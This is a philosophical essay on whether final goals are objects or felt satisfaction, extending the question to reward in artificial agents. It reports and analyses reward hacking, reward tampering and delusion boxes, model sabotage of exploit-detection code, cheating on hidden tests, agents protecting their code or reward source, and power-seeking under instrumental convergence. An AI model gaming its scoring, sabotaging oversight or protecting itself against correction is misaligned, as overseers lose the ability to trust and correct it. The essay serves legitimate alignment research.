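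Unlike people, who can at least imagine what they would lose, Olds's rats couldn't understand what they were giving up when they accepted a crude version of Nozick's offer. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students, about 84 per cent, preferred reality when presented with Nozick's scenario.

According to the encyclopedia, about a third of those who refused did not accept Nozick's conditions. Some worried that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had asked readers to ignore this because everyone else could plug in too. A person who refuses for the sake of her children does want something besides pleasant experiences, but her answer doesn't show that she values reality in itself.

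### Attachment to the present life

A more serious problem with the original verdict is that, in Nozick's story, reality is also the life you already have. You may refuse the machine because you care about reality or because you don't want to give up your present life.

Felipe De Brigard, in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), separated the two by reversing the experience machine story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to unplug. If you stay, the operators will remove your memory of the conversation, according to the scenario text in *a response to experience machine* (2022).

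De Brigard gave different groups of students different information about the real life that awaited them:

| What they heard about their real life | Share who chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is not at all like the life they have known | 59% |

If the students had cared only about living in reality, nearly all of them would have left, but about half stayed. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In the group told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality, and this is the fairer figure to compare with the large majority who choose it in Nozick's thought experiment. The encyclopedia instead uses the 13 per cent who chose reality in the group told that it was a prison, and few people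 would leave even a dull life for that.

These results weaken Nozick's argument without giving much support to the view that people want only pleasure. Someone who cares only about how life feels should leave an ordinary life for a more enjoyable one in Monaco, but half the students given that choice stayed. If they stayed because they were attached to a particular life, they wanted something other than pleasure. They may instead have doubted that being rich would make them happier, or disliked the risk. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the factors that may explain people's choices.

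Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. In his version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and most of his enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and won't remember choosing. Of the students who read this, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be best for him.

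Support for the machine therefore rose by about 40 percentage points from Nozick's scenario to this one. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of the rise to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Only the last change directly concerns the status quo, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. So attachment to one's present life seems to matter a good deal, but it doesn't explain the whole rise.

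Some of this attachment may be to other people. Basil Smith (2011) objected that leaving De Brigard's machine means losing everyone you know. When Smith emphasised that people would have to start again in reality, 71 per cent preferred to stay. Weijers asked about entering a machine instead. When he asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to accept a place in one, 42 per cent said yes. This rose to 68 per cent among another 101 who were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would have no further contact with them.

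In both versions the machine would provide convincing copies of the same people. Anyone who wanted only the experience of being with them should have accepted in the first version, but most refused. But feelings could easily explain why more people accepted in the second version, since staying out would now be lonely. Weijers also asked his respondents to ignore the effects on others and say what was best for *themselves*, so some who said yes might have refused a real offer for the sake of their families.

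### What people will give up for reality

In Weijers's story about Boris, the machine offers a much more enjoyable life. Someone who chooses it might want only pleasure, or might also care about reality but value the extra pleasure more.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality, and asked 81 people which life Boris should choose for his own sake. Seventy-three chose reality. Most of the other eight seemed to have ticked the wrong box or to think that the machine would be safer or more enjoyable after all.

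According to the encyclopedia, Rowland gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good, a mistake serious enough to severely undermine his study. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have divided about evenly between the options, and that only one of the 73 gave an explanation that amounted to indifference. This is a good reply to the charge that most of them were indifferent, but it doesn't show how much they cared, because even someone who only suspects that reality matters has a reason to choose it when they give up nothing by doing so.

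The two versions of the Boris story suggest that R is above zero for most people but often small enough for a large gain in pleasure to outweigh it. About 45 per cent of Weijers's students still chose reality for Boris when the machine offered far more enjoyment. De Brigard's prison and Monaco groups fit this pattern, since fewer students wanted reality when it was very unpleasant.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people would accept an experience machine, while 53 per cent would accept a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. According to the encyclopedia, the pill would change how people felt without changing their perception of the world. This suggests that some of those who refuse the machine don't object to artificial pleasure as long as they don't lose touch with what is going on around them.

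All these answers are about imaginary cases, and small changes in wording affect them. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that philosophers' training does not protect them from such biases, and the encyclopedia adds that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story. I therefore put little weight on any one percentage. But a person who wanted only pleasant feelings would accept every version of the machine that offered more of them, and in each of these surveys a large share of people did not.

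### If the thought of the outcome satisfies now

Someone who believes that the final goal is always satisfaction can still reply that perhaps people always act for the sake of how the thought of an outcome makes them feel *now*. The woman who pays for her brother's operation can enjoy the thought of his recovery as soon as she sends the money, even if she never hears from him again. Someone who refuses the machine gets rid of the unpleasant thought of floating in a tank.

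According to the encyclopedia, Matthew Silverstein (2000) claimed that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in reality. The encyclopedia replies that this requires unconscious desires for which there is no proof. But many people feel conscious distress at the idea of plugging in, and the encyclopedia accepts that avoiding this distress may partly explain why they refuse.

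But a pleasant thought may cause a person to act without being the goal of the action, as in Moore's example of the port. The satisfaction account requires that the woman send the money *in order to* enjoy thinking about her brother's recovery, so any cheaper way of getting that enjoyment should suit her at least as well. Stocks and colleagues told people that they would soon forget, and so escape their unpleasant thoughts, but those who felt empathy helped anyway.

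However, participants expected to forget soon, not immediately, so they might still have felt bad at the moment of refusing. Sober and Wilson thought a hedonist could explain the refusal of the experience machine in a similar way, by saying that people find the thought of plugging in so unpleasant that they refuse before they can enjoy any of the benefits.

This reply works only if people give very little weight to their later feelings. Suppose the thought of plugging in causes someone 5 units of distress, and the machine would give her 1,000 extra units of pleasure over her life. If she wants as much satisfaction as possible over time, she should put up with the distress, as people do when they go to the dentist.

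A defender can say that future benefits motivate us only through present thoughts, and that the thought of healthy teeth is pleasant enough to get us to the dentist. But then the thought of a lifetime of bliss should be pleasant too. If the thought of leaving her brother outweighs it, her concern for him is again what explains her distress.

Cialdini's placebo could be a better test than forgetting, because someone who believes that her mood is fixed can't expect any thought to improve it, even immediately. If she still helps as much as before, she isn't helping to feel better now. If she helps less, and the placebo hasn't merely distracted her, the fallback gains support. The existing results conflict, so this would be worth testing with much larger groups and a check on how much attention people still pay to the victim.

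A drug that actually dulled feelings would be less informative. If people kept helping, that would count against the fallback. But if they stopped, it might be because they had lost their concern for the victim along with the feeling. If concern depends on emotion, we would also expect them to stop under the object account.

Experimenters could also ask people how each option feels while they are deciding. Suppose a woman has to choose whether to report her brother for a serious crime. She says that the thought of reporting him feels worse than the thought of keeping quiet and that she expects to feel worse afterwards if she reports him, but she does it because she wants his victims to be safe. Such a case would be strong evidence against the fallback if her account were reliable and other measures of distress agreed with it. A defender of the fallback could reasonably question the measurements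 if he could suggest better ones. But if he insists that she must have found reporting him more satisfying because she did it, he is using "satisfaction" to mean whatever a person chooses, and no evidence could refute him.

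## Reward and what it stands for in artificial agents

Suppose an engineer trains a household robot to fetch bread. A camera is pointed at the table, and a program sends the robot's learning system a reward signal of 1 when the camera detects bread and 0 when it doesn't. After many attempts, the robot reliably brings bread from the larder to the table.

The robot's terminal goal might be the reward, or it might be bread on the table, the result the engineer wanted the reward to track. The robot might instead pursue anything loaf-shaped, or it might have only a set of habits that happen to get bread to the table.

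All of these robots would behave the same way in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. One way to tell some of these goals apart would be to give the robot a photograph of a loaf that it could hold under the camera.

### How far reward resembles a drive

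Like drives in Pepper's account, reward determines which of the robot's attempts count as mistakes. But hunger also gets the woman out of her chair, whereas reward arrives only after the robot has acted. If the engineer disconnects the reward program after training, the robot keeps fetching bread.

The robot also does not need to feel its reward, whereas the hungry woman has pangs that she can try to get rid of. When a language model is trained with rewards, a separate program usually uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters, and the model need not receive the reward as an input.

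A person's hunger stops when she has eaten enough, but an ordinary reward signal has no such stopping point. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for every loaf it puts on the table, the hundredth loaf adds as much to its total as the first, so a robot that maximised its total reward would keep putting out more bread.

Designers can build in something closer to a drive. *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (Corbacho, 2019) defines an autonomous agent partly by a set of internal drives, each with a maximum level and a rule for reducing it. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (Muraven, 2017) proposes giving artificial systems several independent goals that compete, as people's goals do. Such a system would turn to something else once it had satisfied a goal. Muraven would also have it tire of suppressing its other goals, because a system without fatigue may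 pursue one goal to excess.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what idealised agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. Their agents have unlimited computing power, learn which possible environments fit their observations, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. A "delusion box" sits between each agent and the world, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another.

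| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
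| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world |

The agents have to learn that the box exists. Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent gives to this, and let r̄ be the reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ring and Orseau show that the agent will start using the box no later than when

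P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that there is one. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure.

The goal-seeking agent can be easier to tempt, because its utility halves with each step it takes to succeed. If the real task takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes four, a successful fake is worth 64 times as much as the real task. The agent will therefore try the fake once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 64 chance that the box exists.

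Ring and Orseau define this agent's goal over its observations alone, so its choice of a delusion is not the problem for the object account that it appears to be. The agent resembles a woman who only wants to read that her brother has recovered from his operation, and who would therefore be content with false letters saying so. Their list does not include an agent with a goal in the world itself, like a woman who wants her brother to recover.

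Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is also less complete than the table suggests, because it covers only a version that already knows the true environment. They say they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

A person who is no longer hungry can forget about food, but a reinforcement-learning agent doesn't stop acting once it has its maximum reward. Ring and Orseau consider agents whose code can be altered by the environment. If such an agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, it can lose reward only if its code is changed so that it no longer does this, and it has to keep guarding against that change. They argue that, under fairly special conditions, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

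### Judging plans by the bread

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner serves its designers' goals only as long as doing so brings reward. He proposed replacing reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of interaction with the world. That history includes the agent's actions, so one in which the robot held up a photograph can score zero even if the camera registered bread. When designers can't write down the right function, the agent starts with many candidates and learns from experience which are more likely to be correct.

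In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can cheat its reward signal. It can change the program that computes its reward, or it can falsify the program's input. They count Olds and Milner's rats and people's use of drugs for pleasure as real cases of getting reward directly. To prevent the first kind of cheating, they propose having the agent judge all future plans by its current reward function.

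Suppose the robot has three plans, and that fetching bread succeeds nine times out of ten:

| Plan | Reward it would receive | Value by the present program, from the camera image | Value by whether there is bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch bread | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewrite the program so that it always gives 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold a photograph under the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises future reward will cheat, either by rewriting its program or by using the photograph. A robot that judges outcomes by its present program won't rewrite it, because that program gives 0 to an empty table. But it will still use the photograph, because the program scores only the image. Only the robot in the last column goes to the larder.

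That robot can tell whether there is bread only through its sensors. Bill Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The robot remembers holding up the photograph, so its model contains a photograph and no bread. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents this as the natural way to avoid wireheading but concedes that the model has to be accurate. It adds that an inaccurate model will cause simpler disasters first, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

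If a robot brings a plaster loaf to the table because it thinks the loaf is bread, it has made the kind of mistake Perry allowed for. It has failed by its own standard and could discover its error. A robot that only wanted its camera to register bread would have no error to correct, because the camera did register bread.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a rational agent would protect itself against "counterfeit" utility. If the robot wants bread on the table and considers a change that would make it content with photographs of bread, it will judge the change by what it wants now and reject it, for the same reason the woman refused the false letters.

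But Omohundro's argument depends on the agent already wanting something beyond the signal. For a robot whose terminal goal is a 1 from the reward program, a 1 it gets with a photograph isn't counterfeit. The argument describes how an agent of Perry's kind would behave, but gives no reason to think that training produces one.

Counterfeiting doesn't require an agent that wants the signal, as one of Omohundro's examples shows. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko rated its own rules by how useful they were, and one rule got a high rating by attaching its name to other rules that were doing well. The rule had no goals, but Eurisko kept whatever rules scored highly, including this one.

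### Would an advanced agent test the camera?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from the agent's uncertainty about where its reward comes from. The robot's experience is equally consistent with bread on the table bringing reward and with an image of bread in the camera bringing it. Putting a photograph of bread in front of the camera would show which of the two is right.

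Suppose the robot expects to work for 1,000 days. Fetching bread earns 0.9 a day, or 900 in all. If the image is what counts, photographs would earn 1,000. If bread is what counts, trying a photograph once loses 0.9, and the robot can go back to the larder the next day. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected gain from the test is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.9, or about 50. The test is still just worth trying if the robot thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the image is what counts.

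Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably run such a test and then take control of its reward. They consider an agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment, and they assume that:

- it forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does;
- it understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them;
- it has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is what counts;
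- a test of the two hypotheses costs it little;
- an agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out;
- it can probably beat less capable agents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions matter for whether anyone could stop the agent. Engineers could try to make the third and fourth false, for example by designing the camera so that it is difficult to interfere with.

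However, before any of the six, the calculation assumes that the robot plans its actions to get reward, which is why the robot tries to find out what brings reward. A robot that wanted bread on the table could discover that photographs fool the camera and have no use for that fact.

### Turner's objection

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. In his example, someone goes out for pizza, and the taste triggers reward in her brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if she was already having them.

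In the simplest training methods of the kind Turner has in mind, the rule is roughly

change in the system = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

Suppose the robot is equally likely to turn left or right in the hall, and the larder is on the left. With a step size of 1, one rewarded left turn raises the chance of turning left from 0.50 to 0.73, while an unrewarded turn leaves it unchanged. Reward has "stamped in" the left turn, in McDougall's phrase, without giving the robot any thought of reward.

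Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without ever selecting those that want it, contrary to what a defender of the reward hypothesis may say. The defender's reasoning would also imply that animals want reproductive success, because evolution selected for it, but few animals have any such goal. And if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, which is also the only red thing around, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting the object and wanting red things.

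According to some theorems, certain learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine very rewarding would end up crossing the world to get it. But they apply only to learners that explore far more than any real agent could survive. He adds that an agent that already cares about something else has a reason to avoid a reward button, since pressing it would train the agent to press it again and to neglect what it cares about now.

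This last argument works only if the other goal develops first. Turner expects that it usually will, and recommends keeping the button away from a system until the system can understand what pressing it would do. He also accepts that trained agents may come to care about reward a little. In a footnote he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without any pleasure. If he is right, his own example partly describes someone who wants satisfaction.

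### Replies to Turner

The objection Turner's critics have pressed hardest is that whether reward is the optimization target depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. Some systems, such as Ring and Orseau's agents, choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring, so reward is part of the decision. Turner later added a note limiting the essay's scope to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without such predictions.

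Even a system that plans for reward may not seek the reward signal itself. A chess program plans for a win by considering positions on the board. If its model of the world doesn't include the computer that records the result, it can't form a plan to alter the record.

Language models raise a different difficulty. Unlike the robot in the hall, which knows nothing about reward when its training starts, a language model has already read a great deal about reward, scoring and tests. It may well be thinking about how a grader will mark its answer, and if the answer does well, training will strengthen that way of thinking. Turner writes in his essay that he had not yet tried to analyse this case.

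He also saw how varied training could favour reward as a motive. If a system writes sonnets in one exercise and solves mazes in the next, thoughts about mazes help only with mazes, while thoughts about reward could help with both. He answered that other motives would produce the same actions and receive the same reinforcement. That is true, but a single motive that works in every task may be easier to learn than a separate one for each.

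Some of the disagreement is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes a state that an agent is trying to reach from a measure of how well it has done, and applies the distinction to Turner's claim. Reward measures success during training, but like the merchant's balance, it need not be what the agent is trying to reach.

### One behaviour, several motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, ask which motives would lead a system to behave during training in ways that preserve those motives. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, groups the answers into three families. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or something close to it such as influence after training, for its own sake. "Schemers" want the same things as means to some long-term goal. "Kludges" have a collection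 of narrower aims, such as pleasing the user, that happened to bring reward.

| What the system finally wants | What reward is to it |
|---|---|
| Reward in the present exercise | The terminal goal |
| Influence on how the trained system behaves | A subordinate goal |
| Some long-term result in the world | A subordinate goal |
| Several narrower things that used to bring reward | Not a goal, only the cause of its goals |

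All of them may behave identically in training but differently later. Suppose a fault lets the system record a high reward for failed work, but developers would discard the system if they noticed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* predicts that a system that wants only reward on the current task would exploit the fault. One that wanted influence after training might not, to avoid being discarded.

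Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that wanting reward or influence is a simple motive that applies in every context. A schemer also has to keep working out that reward serves its real goal, and training might remove this extra step because it never improves the behaviour. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* describes seeking reward in the current episode as the more likely of the two reward-seeking outcomes, but calls the matter "not obvious".

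These arguments address which motives would survive if they arose, but provide no evidence that they have arisen. According to the follow-up, the model leaves out reflection, by which a system might revise its own motives, and reflection could turn out to be the main cause of those motives.

### Score or task in language models

Language models often get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call "reward hacking". This behaviour doesn't by itself show that they are seeking the score. If a model repeats a trick by rote because training strengthened it, Redwood Research classes that as reward hacking but not as reward-seeking. Similarly, a student who writes long answers because they have always earned good marks may no longer be thinking about marks.

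In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to exploit weak scoring. They then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training, choosing ones whose scoring they knew it could exploit. The model learned to exploit the scoring, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such exploits, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

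The exploits could be a learned habit, since the model had read about them and then earned reward for using them. The sabotage can't be a habit in that narrow sense, but it isn't clear evidence of a desire for reward either, because the model may have come to act like the sort of character that cheats.

A further result supports this second explanation. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, it did so as often as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The two versions of the model were rewarded for the same tricks but learned quite different things, so the reward a model receives does not by itself determine what it ends up pursuing.

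METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as trying to do better by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

The cheating was common enough to spoil the measurement. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

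METR was measuring the model's capabilities rather than its goals. The model seems to have found different methods in different environments, which looks more like pursuing a result than repeating a fixed trick. Judged by persistence and learning, the two marks of purpose, that result would be passing the check. But a general habit of looking for gaps in tests could produce the same behavior, as could a sincere misreading of the task as "make the tests pass". METR also thinks the wording of its instructions affected how often models cheated.

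Passing a check is different from obtaining the reward signal. In an Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), models practised increasingly serious ways of gaming their tasks and then had access to the code that computed their own reward, which they altered in well under 1 per cent of trials. This counts against the idea that gaming a task quickly leads to wanting the reward itself, although those models were much less capable than the ones METR tested in 2026.

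The experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) came closest to those in which Adams and Dickinson changed what a food was worth to rats. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader by training it further on documents they had written for the purpose. The new beliefs put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of users or developers, as when a grader prefers short answers and users want long ones. The researchers then measured how often the model did what each party preferred.

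Models increasingly followed the grader's preference as reinforcement learning went on. The average shift in behaviour towards that preference was 33 per cent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 per cent in a version that the researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its scoring.

An ordinary habit doesn't explain this well. If training had only taught the model to give long answers, it would keep giving them whatever it read about the grader. The model could still have a very general habit of doing what it believes graders like, but a habit that changes with the model's beliefs about how to succeed is hard to tell from a goal.

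The goal, if there is one, may be the grader's approval rather than the reward signal, just as a student can want a teacher's good opinion without caring about the recorded grade. The comparison between the two versions of gpt-oss-120b shows that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it does not show that ordinary training has that large an effect.

### Offering the score without the task

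Redwood Research describes an "honest test" for AI models that resembles the doctor's pill. Developers tell a model, truthfully, that it controls its own training inside an isolated system, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only reward in the current exercise should do so.

But a model may not believe the offer, just as the woman might refuse the pill because she doesn't trust the doctor. It could expect the developers to interrupt it and train it not to accept. If developers did train models on such tests, a model might learn to distrust them but still want reward as much as before.

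If a model did want reward, developers might be able to satisfy that desire. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a model to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who controls its food but is less useful when the trainer can't see it or when food is lying around. The paper proposes giving the model nearly the maximum reward as long as it isn't caught undermining its developers, with a small bonus for good work.

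Suppose a model wants only reward, which ranges from 0 to 1 for each task. If it is already guaranteed 0.99, it has no reason to try a trick that has a 0.9 probability of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0. Its want is satisfied in the sense that it no longer affects what the model does. This satisfaction is less complete than the end of hunger, because the model would still have a reason to try a trick that was certain to work.

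The method wouldn't work for a model whose goal was lasting influence, or one that pursued reward only as a means to it. It could even make such a model more dangerous by satisfying its harmless goals and leaving the others to control its behavior.

Redwood Research tried a version of the offer on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with charity donations as payment. In one of two attempts the model reluctantly chose an option, and in the other it rejected both. It mostly denied having such preferences. A model that did want reward might also deny it if it expected developers to disapprove, so its choices in real tasks would be better evidence than its answers.

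## The convergence argument under each account of the final goal

According to an influential argument, a robot whose final goal is a high reward signal and one whose final goal is bread on the table would pursue those goals in much the same way. Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), predicted that almost any capable agent would try to survive, keep its final goal unchanged, acquire resources and improve its abilities. Bostrom called this claim instrumental convergence.

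Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which reverses Pepper's use of the word. Pepper's drives set the final goal, whereas Omohundro's are subordinate goals.

### The steps of the argument

The argument has five steps:

1. An intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
2. Whatever its final goal is, an agent is usually more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps the same goal, and has more resources and better abilities.
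3. A rational agent pursues whatever makes its final goal more likely.
4. So most intelligent and rational agents will pursue these four things.
5. They may do so at people's expense, because people use the same resources and could switch the agents off.

One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire as many as it can. It might cooperate with people while this helped. But Bostrom warned that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

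Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that intelligent agents that plan strategically will, by default, have reasons to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any objective. If enough of them succeeded, people could permanently lose control over their own future.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to step 3. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and he might fail. The woman who has just had lunch leaves the larder key on its hook for a similar reason.

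Some people reply that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes that we know something about its desires, which step 1 rules out. That seems right about most drawbacks but not about lost time. Gathering resources delays almost any goal, and a more capable agent would need less time to gather them.

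Step 5 needs more support than the others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help most agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good objection if artificial agents have several goals, as people do, but an agent that wanted only digits of pi would have no such concerns to restrain it.

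### Goals with and without a limit

The dispute between Perry and Pepper suggests two kinds of final goal for an artificial agent, an object and the satisfaction of a drive. Each kind can be limited or unlimited:

| Final goal | What would complete it | What more resources could add |
|---|---|---|
| As many loaves as possible | Nothing | More loaves |
| One loaf on the table | One loaf | A better chance of getting the loaf |
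| The end of hunger | A meal | A better chance of getting the meal |
| A reward signal that stays high indefinitely | Nothing | Protection for the source of the signal |

The convergence argument is strongest for the agent that wants as many loaves as possible, because it never has enough loaves and every field, oven and hour of its own existence could bring more.

The convergence argument works much less well for an agent that wants something done only once. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery.

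Suppose that going straight to the shop succeeds with probability 0.95. Gathering resources first would raise the probability to 0.97, but the delay would reduce the value of the milk from 1 to 0.9. The expected value of going at once is 0.95, and that of gathering resources first is 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873, so the agent goes at once.

The result depends on the numbers. If the delay reduced the milk's value by less than about 2 per cent, the agent should gather resources, and if waiting did not reduce it at all, even a tiny improvement in the agent's chances would justify any amount of preparation. The agent should also prepare if the task is hard. If acting immediately had only a 0.5 chance of success, the 0.873 from preparing first would clearly be better. An agent that wants a single proof of a very difficult theorem might therefore want a great many computers, even though it will have no use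 for them afterwards.

The calculation is the same if the agent is hungry and wants its hunger to end. We just replace the milk with a meal, and the value of the milk with the value of not being hungry.

In the version of the probabilistic account that Sharadin (2024) prefers in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Whether resources make a goal more likely, as step 2 claims, therefore depends on the alternative. Gathering resources makes the delivery of milk more likely than doing nothing would, but it may not make it more likely than going straight to the shop would, if the shop is about to close. Defending step 2 would require showing that acquiring extreme amounts of resources is better than the agent's other options for nearly every goal. Sharadin argues that neither this account of promotion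 nor the main alternative, on which an action promotes a goal by fitting it in some way, supports such a claim.

But for some goals the comparison does favour preparation. Suppose that an agent wants a reward signal to stay high for 100 periods, and in each period there is a 1 per cent risk that it will lose the signal for good. If it does nothing about the risk, it can expect about 63 periods of signal. It could instead spend the first five periods without the signal, protecting the machine that produces it, and so cut the later risk to 0.1 per cent. The risk remains 1 per cent while it works, so the calculation is

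expected periods of signal = 0.99⁵ × (0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999⁹⁵) ≈ 86

The agent gains about 23 periods by giving up five. The chance that the signal is still on at the end rises from 37 to 86 per cent.

This agent protects itself because it has a long future. If the signal were to last only 40 periods, the same work would slightly reduce the expected total, but at 41 or more it would increase it. Impatience can also make the work not worth doing. If each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent's expected total over 100 periods is about 9.1 without the work and 5.6 with it, so the agent skips the work and takes the signal for as long as it lasts.

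Protecting the signal also has diminishing returns. After the first five periods of work, the agent could spend five more on reducing the risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. With 100 periods in total, this would lower the expected total signal from about 86 to about 85. With 10,000 periods, the same work would raise it from about 950 to about 6,000. An agent that wants a very long-lasting signal may therefore put extraordinary effort into protecting it, even though the signal never gets any higher.

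All these figures would be the same for an agent that wanted a fresh loaf on the table in each period and did not care about reward. So whether an agent gathers resources and protects itself seems to depend more on its time horizon, the limits of its goal and the difficulty of its task than on whether its goal is an object or the satisfaction of a drive.

### After the agent gets what it wants

An agent may continue after getting what it wanted because it isn't certain that it has succeeded. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the example of an agent that has to make a million paperclips and then keeps checking, since it can never be completely sure it has made enough. Suppose the household robot is 99 per cent sure there is a real loaf on the table. If a spare would raise this to 99.9 per cent, fetching it is worth 0.009 times the value of the loaf. A second spare might be worth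 another 0.0009. The robot would soon stop if fetching spares had even a small drawback, but if it has no other goals and there is no drawback to the effort, it will go on adding them.

Here the choice between object and satisfaction does make a difference. Once the woman's hunger has ended, it no longer moves her, so she doesn't go back to the larder to make sure she really ate. An artificial agent with a drive of this kind would stop for the same reason. But a designer could lose this advantage by making the agent maximise the probability that its drive is satisfied. The agent would then still have a reason to act after satisfying the drive, because it could try to raise that probability further.

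A drive can also return after it has been satisfied. An agent that acts only on its present hunger will ignore the larder whenever it has eaten enough. An agent that plans ahead, like the woman who fetches the key after lunch because she expects to be hungry tonight, has a reason to store food and protect itself for as long as it expects to be hungry again. It is then much like the agent with the signal. It can eat only so much in a day, but there is no obvious limit to how secure its food supply could be.

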